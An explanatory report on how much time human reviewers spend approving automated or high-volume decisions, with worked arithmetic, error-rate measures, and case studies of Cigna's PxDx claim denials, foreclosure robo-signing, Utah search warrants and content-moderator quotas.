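# Review time per decision in high-volume automated processes

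## What is high-volume review, and how is time per decision measured?

In high-volume review, a computer system produces many decisions and a person must approve each one before it takes effect. Insurers use it for claims, online platforms use it for flagged posts, and software companies increasingly use it for code written by AI agents. The reviewer's role is to notice wrong outputs and stop them. How well this works depends partly on review time, which is the time a person spends examining one case before approving or changing the decision. As volume grows, review time can shrink to minutes or seconds.

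The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls oversight "meaningful" when that involvement improves the decisions rather than being a procedural formality. Meaningful and purely formal oversight can look identical from outside, since both leave a name and an approval on the record. The time spent on a review is one of the few traces of what happened before the approval.

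### The review queue

In a hypothetical benefits agency, software reads the data in an application and proposes "refuse", perhaps with a score and a line of explanation. The case joins a queue. A reviewer opens it and sees the proposal, the explanation and part of the file. She approves the refusal, changes it, or passes the case to a colleague. The software records her choice, the letter goes out, and the next case appears. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a design proposal for software built around AI agents, describes the same cycle, in which the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer some context, records the decision and resumes accordingly.

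The phrase "some part of the file" matters because somebody chose what goes on the screen, and the proposal already rests on steps the software took before the reviewer arrived. If the mistake is in a bank statement that the screen omits, an extra ten minutes with the screen won't reveal it. Authority matters too, and the EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to be right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists four requirements: usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the standing to step in and some way to alter what happens next. Where these are missing, approval is mostly a formality, so enough time is necessary for a real review but doesn't guarantee one.

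### When cases outrun reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the arithmetic of a queue as a single condition:

$$V \times L \leq C$$

Here $V$ is the number of cases that need review in a period, $L$ is the reviewer time each case needs at the depth the institution requires, and $C$ is review capacity, the total reviewer time available in that period. Suppose the benefits agency receives 1,000 cases a day and each needs six minutes, for a total of 100 hours of work. If sixteen reviewers each have five hours a day for review, capacity is 80 hours, and the agency can review only 80% of the cases at the required depth.

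Something then has to give, and there are four main candidates:

- The backlog grows, by 200 cases a day, or 2,000 after two working weeks.
- The agency hires four more reviewers.
- Reviewers see 800 cases, and the agency either turns the other 200 away or lets them through unseen.
- Reviewers see all 1,000 cases and spend 4.8 minutes on each.

The last of these, thinner review, is the hardest to notice. A backlog produces complaints and a waiting-time figure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that when AI monitors raise a surge of flags and staff take longer to review and fix the problems, the delay should be treated as a warning that the human layer is under stress. Thinner review gives no such warning, because every case still carries an approval. The institution also learns only about the errors its reviewers catch, so if they catch fewer, the machine can appear to have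 improved. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, list "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among their concerns.

Hiring more reviewers is a temporary solution. Naito shows that if load grows at a compound rate and capacity grows linearly, load eventually exceeds capacity, however much slack there was at the start. If load grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the staff delays that point by 2.6 years.

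Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and its weakest part is probably $L$, because cases differ so much. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes far less work to examine than one with fifty claims and 120 pages. The institution also chooses "the depth the institution requires," so an agency that wants the inequality to hold can declare that four minutes is enough. The formula alone gives no grounds for disputing this, so a challenge would need evidence about errors.

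### Catching errors and creating them

Suppose the agency later audits 1,000 reviewed cases and establishes which of the software's proposals were wrong.

| | Reviewer overturned | Reviewer approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output was wrong | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Output was correct | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 49 | 951 | 1,000 |

The machine error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before review, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, here 30 of 50, or 60%. The false overturn rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns, here 19 of 950, or 2%.

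After review, 39 decisions are wrong, made up of 20 errors the reviewer missed and 19 correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturned. That is fewer than the 50 that were wrong before review, but the improvement is smaller than a 60% catch rate might suggest. If the false overturn rate had been 4%, the reviewer would have overturned 38 correct decisions, leaving 58 wrong, and the agency would have done better without review. France's data protection authority, CNIL (2024), says human intervention can worsen results, either because people accept a system's suggestions blindly or because they reject them on principle, which it calls aversion bias.

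Both rates are needed to judge a reviewer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well job candidates check AI-assisted work, borrows a measure from signal detection theory:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA)$$

$H$ is the catch rate, $FA$ is the false overturn rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each rate into units of the normal distribution. The reviewer in the table has a $d'$ of about 2.3. A colleague who overturned every twentieth case without reading any would have a rate of about 5% on both measures, so his $d'$ would be zero, which is chance performance. He would still overturn 5% of cases, the same as the machine error rate, so a manager who watched only the overall share of overturned decisions would find nothing wrong. The time floor is the review time below which nobody does better than chance.

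A catch rate also depends on which errors the reviewer faces. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) compares how often a checker misses a system's own errors with how often it misses errors from an independent source. If the reviewer in the table misses 20% of errors from an independent source, we would expect them to miss 10 of the 50 machine errors. They missed 20, so the ratio is two. Cases that are hard for the machine tend to be hard for the person too, and a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it.

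### Automation bias

That last effect is close to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error it produces. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, as when a reviewer signs a wrong refusal because the software proposed it. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem the software did not flag, such as a forged payslip in an application marked "approve".

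A low catch rate can result from difficult cases or too little time, so it doesn't prove automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, describes a more specific measure, which counts the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then adopts a wrong output. This requires the person to judge the case before seeing the output. An ordinary queue shows the output from the start, so its records can't be used to separate bias from difficulty.

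It is unclear how strong automation bias is. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online workers who had no stake in the tasks, and the evidence from experts doing their real work was much weaker. But the EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience.

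According to the survey, online workers produced these results because they try to finish as many tasks as fast as possible. A professional reviewer with a quota (a number of cases to complete in a period) has a similar incentive, so the results may be relevant to them too. It is less clear whether time pressure itself increases automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that theory predicts this effect but that the findings are inconsistent. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU's AI Act names.

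### Three ways to get a time figure

Review time alone doesn't measure quality. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief. One checks it against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Judged only by time, the second analyst did better. Review times should therefore be reported with an error rate. They should also be reported with their source, because the three usual sources measure different things.

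**Logged time** comes from software that records when a reviewer opens a case, clicks within it and closes it. Researchers have studied such logs extensively in hospital record systems, and the main lesson is that the measured time depends heavily on how analysts treat pauses. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies. Of the 58 that measured active use, only 34 explained or referenced their definition of it, and only eight of the 102 reported checking any measure against another source.

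The cut-offs for inactivity ranged from five seconds to five minutes. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, which covers 200,081 American physicians, uses the five-second cut-off. *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors* counts every gap of up to five minutes as work. Three minutes of reading without touching the mouse would count as a few seconds of work under the first rule and three minutes under the second. The short cut-off leaves out reading, which is most of what a reviewer does, while the long one includes time when the screen is idle and the reviewer is on the phone.

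Logs can also measure the wrong interval. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes two measures that Meta records for each code change. "TimeInReview" includes the wait for a reviewer, while "TimeSpent" covers only the time reviewers have the review page open. When Meta began naming an individual reviewer for changes previously assigned only to a team, TimeInReview fell by 11.6%, with no sign that people looked at the code for less time. An organisation that reported TimeInReview as its review time would mostly be reporting waiting time. TimeSpent is also ambiguous when several people review a change, because six minutes may mean one person reading carefully or three people glancing at it for two minutes each.

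**Implied time** is working time divided by the number of cases decided. Journalists and courts usually use this measure because it requires only those two totals. If an official works eight hours and signs 480 orders, the average order received at most one minute, even if the official remembers spending longer. The true average is lower because the eight hours also include meetings, email and lunch.

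The ceiling on average time per decision is accurate only if the working hours are. In *Four minutes for a patient, twenty seconds for a relative*, Becker, Kempf and colleagues (2010) followed doctors at a German university hospital whose legal working day was 480 minutes but whose observed day averaged 659. Using the official hours would have set the ceiling more than a quarter too low. Batches cause a different problem. If a reviewer signs fifty cases with one click, as doctors at the insurer Cigna reportedly did with denials, dividing hours by cases gives an average review time for files that nobody opened.

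**A reviewer's own account** is sometimes the only evidence available. The doctors in the German study estimated that they spent 226 minutes a day on documentation and 133 minutes talking with patients, but the observed times were 148 and 79 minutes. Their estimate for the whole day, 644 minutes, was almost correct. People seem to know how long they worked but to be poor at estimating how much time each task took. *Electronic health record (EHR) training program identifies a new tool* found that clinicians' estimates of their after-hours computer time were two to three times the logged figure, although the two were almost perfectly correlated (0.99). This suggests that self-reports can be used to rank people by workload even when the reported times are badly wrong.

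The log isn't necessarily accurate in such comparisons. *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout* found a gap of more than five hours between perceived and logged time, and suggests that respondents may have counted email and logging in, which the log left out. None of these studies concerns people approving machine decisions. Reviewers who must defend their approvals have a reason to remember their reading as careful, so the error in their estimates could well be larger.

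All three methods usually produce a mean, which can be unlike almost every actual case. In *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026), for example, an AI agent carried out 330 account reviews with a mean of 3.6 tool calls per review, but the median was one, and the top 1% of reviews took 16 or more. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) covers whether institutions measure operators' average reaction time, along with error detection and override frequency, but an average alone would miss this kind of skew.

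### One day's work, three figures

The reviewer at the benefits agency decides 240 cases in an eight-hour day. She approves 200 of them from a list, in four batches of fifty, and spends five minutes scanning each batch. She opens the other 40 individually: 30 take four minutes each and ten take sixteen. Her review time totals 300 minutes. She spends the other 180 minutes on breaks, a meeting and email. Her software has a five-second idle cut-off and records 80 active minutes.

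| Source | Calculation | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Logged time | 80 minutes ÷ 240 cases | 20 seconds |
| Implied time | 480 minutes ÷ 240 cases | 2 minutes |
| Her own account | "About seven minutes" | 7 minutes |

All three figures were reported honestly, but none matches the true mean of 75 seconds. Her seven minutes is correct for the 40 cases she opened (280 minutes ÷ 40), which are the ones she remembers. The implied time is a valid upper limit, and the software followed its rule. The median is six seconds because five in six cases were processed in a batch. For most of that day's applicants, even the lowest figure in the table is more than three times the actual review time.

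## How fast do people sign off insurance denials, foreclosure affidavits and search warrants?

The hypothetical benefits agency's batch approvals resemble a real practice at Cigna, an American health insurer that covers or administers plans for 18 million people. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, based on internal company records and interviews with former staff, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. People signing foreclosure affidavits for mortgage companies before 2010 and judges approving search warrants in Utah had somewhat longer.

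### How PxDx worked

Cigna called its system PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor bills Cigna, the bill carries a code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. Software checked these codes against Cigna's list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for each procedure. If the diagnosis was on the list for that procedure, Cigna paid automatically. If it wasn't, the software marked the claim for denial as "not medically necessary" and sent it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims. The medical directors signed these denials in batches.

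Before PxDx, a nurse screened such claims and a medical director then reviewed them. Former executives told ProPublica that this could cost a few hundred dollars per denial, so it was cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PxDx, said that reviewing each rejection by hand would have meant hiring many more doctors.

In 2014, Cigna was paying every claim for a test of the autonomic nervous system without looking at the file. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. A conventional denial would have cost more than that to process. Near-instant sign-off therefore made it worthwhile to issue denials that Cigna would otherwise not have issued. Rising volume shortens reviews, but at Cigna short reviews also increased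 the volume.

Cigna and its former employees disagree about what the medical directors saw. Former employees said that the directors saw no patient records, and two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even the patient's race and gender. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both parties set out their positions, Cigna said that its directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". The accounts differ less than they seem to, since Cigna's list doesn't mention patient records either.

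### 9.6 seconds, 1.2 seconds or 0.2 seconds

One Cigna medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Over 160 working hours, that leaves at most 9.6 seconds per claim. Cigna's internal spreadsheets show an average of 1.2 seconds per claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

| Source | Time per denial | Time needed for 60,000 denials |
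|---|---|---|
| Implied time, from a 160-hour month | At most 9.6 seconds | 160 hours |
| Cigna's internal records | 1.2 seconds | 20 hours |
| A former doctor's account | 0.2 seconds | 3 hours 20 minutes |

The implied time is only an upper limit. At 1.2 seconds each, the denials would have left this director 140 hours for other work. The 1.2 seconds is an average over all the directors, so this one may have been faster or slower.

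The gap between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds is harder to explain. At an average of 1.2 seconds, a batch of fifty takes a minute, six times as long as the former doctor described. The doctor may have been thinking only of the clicking, or the spreadsheets may have included the time a batch took to load. Cigna hasn't made public how it measured the 1.2-second average. It calls the figure inaccurate but offered no other number in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*.

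Which figure is right makes little difference to whether anyone examined the individual patient's case. People read about four words a second, so they could read fewer than forty words even in 9.6 seconds.

The average also doesn't show how few people did most of the work. Three Cigna directors together denied more than 264,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. The total of 300,000 seems likely to cover the same two months, in which case those three signed most of the denials. Cigna sent its directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had cleared.

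### Cigna's defence

Cigna replied that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as vitamin D screening and chemical peels, and that it speeds up payment. The review happens after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of it. The company pays 94% of the claims automatically, and a doctor whose claim is denied can resubmit it with a corrected diagnosis code or appeal. In a press release, Cigna (2023) added that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of its total claims.

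Cigna's policy lists more than 200 diagnoses for which it pays for a vitamin D test. If a claim carries any other diagnosis, the refusal follows from the policy, so a doctor who looks at fifty identical mismatches is arguably making one judgement about a rule. The average time per claim is then a poor measure of how carefully she made that judgement.

But reviewing the rule can't catch an error in an individual case. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which a blood test confirmed. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, saying his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The deciding evidence was in that record, so spending longer on the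 two codes would not have revealed it.

The 94% figure doesn't help much, because it counts the claims that no doctor needed to see. To judge the medical directors, we would need to know how many of the remaining 6% they decided to pay, which Cigna hasn't published. The claim about faster payment is also doubtful for at least the nerve test. Cigna had been paying every claim for that test without review, so adding it to PxDx could hardly have sped up payment.

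The evidence on appeals is thin. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. In a May 2023 letter to the company, reported by ProPublica, the chair of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce cited figures for Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans for people on the federal Medicare programme. Members of those plans appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation (approval before treatment), and about 80% of the appeals succeeded.

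If both figures applied to the 300,000 denials, 15,000 people would have appealed and 12,000 would have won, so at least 4% of the denials would have been wrong. We would know nothing about the 285,000 people who never appealed, so the true error rate could be anywhere between 4% and 99%. Even the 4% is uncertain, because prior authorisation usually concerns more expensive treatment and people tend to appeal when they expect to win.

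If a doctor's office corrects the code and resubmits the claim, and Cigna pays, the correction may never be counted as an appeal. A low appeal rate is then less worrying for patients, but each such payment also means that the original denial rested on a clerical mistake. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, described the insurer's incentive this way: "Why not just deny them all and see which ones come back on appeal?" He had not worked on PxDx.

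### The lawsuits and inquiries

Policyholders sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). They want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denied that the system is an "algorithm".

Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss on 31 March 2025. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs could not point to anything in their plans that required Cigna to pay. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs after a Cigna medical officer stated under oath that Cigna had not used PxDx to deny their insurance claims. He allowed some or all of the other three to continue with their claims that Cigna breached its duties under federal employee benefits law and that it broke California's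 unfair competition law.

The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its process met this requirement. Judge Drozd held that Cigna could not read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (quoted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). He made no finding about how long the doctors spent or what they looked at, because a judge at this stage of a case assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

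By August 2026 only two plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked the court to set a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent the whole class, with the last brief due in March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses are testifying jointly for this case and *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. The documents or testimony could well reveal where the 1.2-second figure came from.

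In May 2023 the House committee asked Cigna for any memos on whether PxDx was legal and the number of denials by each medical director. Insurance officials in several states and at the US Department of Labor said they would look more closely, and two organisations that accredit insurers opened investigations. The public outcome of most of these efforts is unclear.

In April 2026, Cigna accepted a $110,000 penalty in the Maine Bureau of Insurance's *Consent Agreement and Order*, after examiners studied its handling of prior authorisations and appeals in the summer of 2023. Cigna had sent late decisions in 59 of 84 sampled first-level appeals. In 17 of the 67 appeals that concerned treatment decisions, the reviewer lacked the matching clinical background that Maine requires. The order does not mention PxDx, but it bears on Cigna's defence, which relies on appeals to correct errors made in the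 fast review.

### Foreclosure affidavits

In many American states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's home. Before 2010, mortgage companies supported these cases with affidavits in which an employee swore to personally knowing the loan records, stated the amount owed and confirmed that the attached documents were true copies. Courts often ordered foreclosure based on the affidavit, without a trial.

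Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In depositions in 2009 and 2010, he testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. By the same arithmetic as before, he had at most 58 seconds for each. He said that he checked some of the figures against a computer system but did not read everything he was swearing to, and that he did not sign in front of a notary, contrary to what was written in the documents. Signers at other large lenders gave similar testimony, and the practice became known as robo-signing.

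Stephan had up to 48 times as long per document as Cigna's doctors had per claim, but his case was legally simpler. The affidavit stated what the signer himself knew, so if he had not checked the records, the oath was false even when the borrower owed the full amount. The plaintiffs suing Cigna have to show that their plans promised them a doctor's judgement and that signing off a batch does not provide it.

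In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, including GMAC's parent company Ally, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the money was relief for borrowers, such as smaller loan balances. The servicers also agreed that their signers would have personal knowledge of what they swore to, and that they would not pay staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste. The $25 billion was not a penalty for fast signing alone, because it also covered other misconduct, including the mishandling of requests for easier loan terms. The settlement did not establish how many foreclosures were wrong. Many of the borrowers had fallen behind on their loans, and a careful signer would have approved their affidavits too.

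### Search warrants in Utah

American police generally need a judge's approval to search a home. An officer describes the evidence in an affidavit, and the judge decides whether it establishes "probable cause", roughly a fair likelihood of finding evidence of a crime. Utah judges review applications in an electronic system that records when they open and approve each one. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) used these timestamps and the full text of the affidavits to study more than 33,000 applications over three years.

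Judges took a median of three minutes to review a search warrant application. They opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. They approved over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. After accounting for the warrants' length and complexity, the researchers concluded that judges had probably approved many of them without reading them carefully and in full.

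The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) described a judge who spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before approving the search of a massage parlour. If a page holds 250 words, he would have had to read more than twenty times faster than normal to finish the affidavit.

An earlier count from Utah is much lower. Over the twelve months from April 2016, judges approved only about two dozen of some 8,400 electronic warrants (0.3%) in less than a minute, according to Techdirt's *Disrupting The Fourth Amendment* (2018). A change in judges' habits could explain some of the gap, but I suspect most of it comes from differences in how review time was measured.

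The times in Techdirt's examples run from the officer's request to the judge's approval, so they include the wait before the judge opened the file. In the later study, timing starts when the judge opens the file. Meta's two measures of code review differ in the same way.

Electronic systems probably aren't the reason warrant reviews are fast. In a 1985 study cited by de Figueiredo and colleagues, researchers watched 84 warrant proceedings in person and found a median length of two minutes and twelve seconds.

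Utah court officials have offered innocent explanations for very short reviews. A judge who has already rejected a warrant needs little time to check the corrected version, and an officer in a large investigation may submit several affidavits with the same facts. Only about 5% of applications won approval after a resubmission, so resubmissions could explain at most about half of the one-minute approvals, even if judges approved every corrected warrant within a minute. Repeated facts might explain many of the rest. The Utah Judiciary has also told KSL NewsRadio that the study contains inaccuracies and methodological problems.

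### Weak review or good applications?

A 98% approval rate is compatible with both careful and careless review. If two judges each refuse 20 of 1,000 warrant applications, one may have caught every unjustified application she received, while the other caught only 20 of 200. Careful review can even raise the approval rate, because officers who expect a judge to read closely have a reason to submit only well-supported applications.

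The review times are more informative than the approval rate. Judges could be approving so many applications because the applications are good, but a judge can't tell whether a particular one is good without reading it. A judge who approves a long affidavit in under a minute is relying mostly on something else, such as trust in the officer or the knowledge that most applications are fine. Those approvals may be right nearly every time, but the judge would approve the rare bad application too.

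Utah judges did not approve up to 7% of warrant applications on first submission, but most of those were approved when resubmitted. This suggests that judges were asking for changes, which is some evidence of real review. However, when de Figueiredo and colleagues read a random subsample of warrants, they found cases in which review had clearly failed. To estimate a catch rate, someone would have to judge a large random sample of applications independently, without knowing the first judge's decision. Some groups in Utah have proposed a more modest step, requiring judges to explain in writing why they approved a warrant (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019).

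More review time would catch only some of the errors. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in her home after a judge had approved a warrant to enter without knocking. The judge reportedly signed five such warrants in twelve minutes, or 2.4 minutes each, which is close to the Utah median. Investigators later found that officers had lied to obtain the warrant, which even a long review might not have exposed. But a no-knock entry also requires evidence that the occupants are dangerous or likely to destroy evidence. The affidavit contained little or no such evidence about Taylor or her boyfriend, which a judge could have noticed by reading it.

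## How long do content moderators get for each item?

Content moderators, who check posts, images and videos against a platform's rules, get much less time per item than a Utah judge's three minutes. Moderators in India told researchers that they handled about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which leaves less than 20 seconds for each. An American who moderated Facebook posts in 2019 took somewhat longer, but still less than 30 seconds per item.

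### What a moderator decides

Most items enter the queue because a user reported them or software flagged them. According to Silver's *Hard Questions* (2018), a post by Facebook's vice-president of operations, software sends each report to a team that covers the language or the type of violation, and each reviewer works through a queue one post at a time. The reviewer may need only the post itself to judge a nude image, but for a possible slur the system also shows the comments, because one user may mean the word as an insult while another uses it to describe himself.

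The moderator decides whether the item breaks a rule, which rule, and what to do about it. For *The Trauma Floor* (Newton, 2019), a reporter interviewed a dozen current and former employees of Cognizant, a contractor that moderated for Facebook in Phoenix, Arizona. If a moderator there correctly removed a post but chose the wrong reason, the decision counted as an error. Instead of removing an item, a platform can also add a warning label or "de-rank" it, which makes it less visible.

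The Phoenix moderators worked from Facebook's public rules, a longer internal version and a 15,000-word commentary called "Known Questions". At four words a second, the commentary takes about an hour to read, and a moderator with 30 seconds could read 120 words of it. So moderators mostly have to know the rules by heart, because they can't reliably work them out from common sense. In 2019 the rules protected gender but not autism, so a moderator had to remove a call to sterilise men but leave up the same call about autistic people. Facebook usually changed its policies every other Wednesday and sent out smaller updates almost daily. Six people told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated instruction was at the top of their feed.

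### 1,500 items in a shift

The Indian figure comes from *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), which is based on in-depth interviews with 16 moderators. Chatterjee also watched some of them work over a shared screen. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) gives their usual load as around 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, or 15 to 20 seconds each. The time per item appears to be calculated from the load, since eight hours divided by 1,500 is 19 seconds, or 17 if the shift includes an hour of breaks.

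The study's sample of sixteen people is too small to give an industry average, and it reports what they said about their workload rather than logged times. But the Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, a separate study that draws on 38 interviews with Indian moderators, contractors, trade unions and others, similarly found that moderators often had to decide within a few seconds.

| Account | Items per day | Time per item |
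|---|---|---|
| Moderators in India, 2025 | About 1,500 | 15 to 20 seconds |
| Facebook contractor in Phoenix, 2019 | Up to 400 | Under 30 seconds |
| YouTube moderators, from a 2020 lawsuit | 100 to 300 | At most 1.6 to 4.8 minutes |

The Phoenix figures describe one moderator, whom Newton calls Miguel. He made about 1,500 decisions a week, roughly as many as the Indian moderators made in a day. Even 400 items at 30 seconds each would fill only three hours and twenty minutes of his day. Some of the remaining time probably went on breaks, questions to colleagues and waiting for the next item, but the 30-second figure may also leave out the slowest cases.

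The YouTube figures are a former moderator's allegations, reported in The Independent's *Former YouTube content moderator sues site*. The times in the table assume she reviewed for a full eight hours. YouTube had a four-hour daily viewing limit, which the lawsuit says many moderators exceeded. A moderator who kept to the limit and reviewed 300 items would have had 48 seconds for each.

YouTube's moderators spent more time per item, but they didn't necessarily review more carefully. A moderator can take in a photograph at a glance, but a ten-minute video takes ten minutes to watch, and a hundred of them would take nearly seventeen hours. Moderators therefore have to skip through long videos and may miss a violation that lasts a few seconds. TSPA's *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from a professional association for people who do this work, recommends telling reviewers how much of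 a long video to check and marking the relevant moments for them. This saves time, but reviewers depend on the software to mark the right moments.

The number of steps an action takes can also affect moderators' decisions. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (Chatterjee et al., 2025) describes a moderator whose software required two steps to remove a post and four to de-rank it, so she skipped the items that needed de-ranking. Another moderator deleted the words that the software had highlighted in yellow without considering the context. Her supervisor had told her to make sure that no highlighted words remained, so she may have been following that instruction rather than showing automation bias.

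Facebook disputes that it rushes reviewers. Silver wrote that they had no set number of posts to evaluate and that Facebook used its guidelines on review time to plan staff numbers. Miguel had no quota, which is literally consistent with Silver's account, but managers asked him to explain himself when his daily count fell into the 200s.

### What a 98% accuracy score means

Moderators also have an accuracy target. In Phoenix, Facebook randomly selected 50 or 60 of Miguel's decisions each week. A quality assurance worker, also employed by Cognizant, judged each one, and Facebook staff rechecked some of those judgements. Miguel's score was the share of decisions the auditors agreed with. The target was 95%, but the site as a whole usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

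At Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida, the accuracy target was 98%, and Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that the site regularly missed it. Input, citing a VICE News investigation, reported that Facebook moderators were allowed four or five mistakes a month, or a 2% failure rate. This is consistent with auditing 50 or 60 decisions a week, since 2% of the monthly total of 217 to 260 is about four or five.

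A moderator who makes 1,500 decisions a week and gets 98% of them right still makes 30 mistakes. If auditors check 50 of those decisions and are always right, they will find about one mistake on average. One mistake gives a score of 98%, which meets the target, and two give 96%, which misses it. A moderator who is right 98% of the time will therefore miss the target by chance in about one week in four, and a moderator who is right only 95% of the time will meet it in slightly more than one week in four. This makes a weekly score weak evidence of which moderator is better, although Cognizant could fire people over it.

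The auditors aren't always right. Miguel told Newton that "accuracy is only judged by agreement", and that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct. Moderators and auditors learn the same rules from the same instructions, so they are likely to share some misunderstandings. Appeals probably inflate the score, because moderators have reason to contest an unfair error but not a wrong decision that the auditor accepted. One former auditor said that moderators had waited for him in the car park and threatened to beat him up over his rulings.

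Even if auditors made no mistakes, a single accuracy score would not show what share of violations moderators catch. If two posts in every hundred break the rules, a moderator who leaves everything up is 98% accurate but catches no violations. In *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2024), Wei, Zufall and Jia instead recommend reporting both precision, the share of removals that were justified, and recall, the share of violations that the platform acted on.

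Measuring recall takes a lot of work, because someone has to find the violations that everyone missed. If one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a random sample of 10,000 posts will contain only about ten violations. Wei and colleagues show that platforms can reduce this work by using software to pick out groups of posts where violations are more likely and sampling more heavily from them.

### What platforms report in Europe

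The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish figures on their moderation every six months. These must include "indicators of the accuracy" of automated systems, but the law doesn't define accuracy, so platforms can largely choose the measure that suits them.

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). In the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, which was 41% fewer, but 64 more than in the previous half-year, according to Social Media Today. In those six months TikTok removed about 104 million items in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review. That leaves about six million removals involving a person, or roughly 1,600 per moderator. We can't calculate the time per item from this because the count excludes items that moderators reviewed and left up.

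TikTok's error figures are hard to compare:

- TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gives an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, without saying what it measured.
- For the second half of 2025, TikTok said that 97.6% of automated enforcement decisions were "confirmed as correct", as Social Media Today reported. TikTok also began counting removed comments in that period, so the drop may reflect a change in what it counted.
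- Worldwide, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8%, twice the error rate implied by the 97.6% figure.

The last figure is probably the most useful, but it misses wrongful removals that nobody challenged. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a much larger denominator. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the "hundreds of billions" of items people post in a quarter. If the total were 300 billion, 0.1% would be 300 million wrongful removals. We would need to know how many items Meta removed to judge that record.

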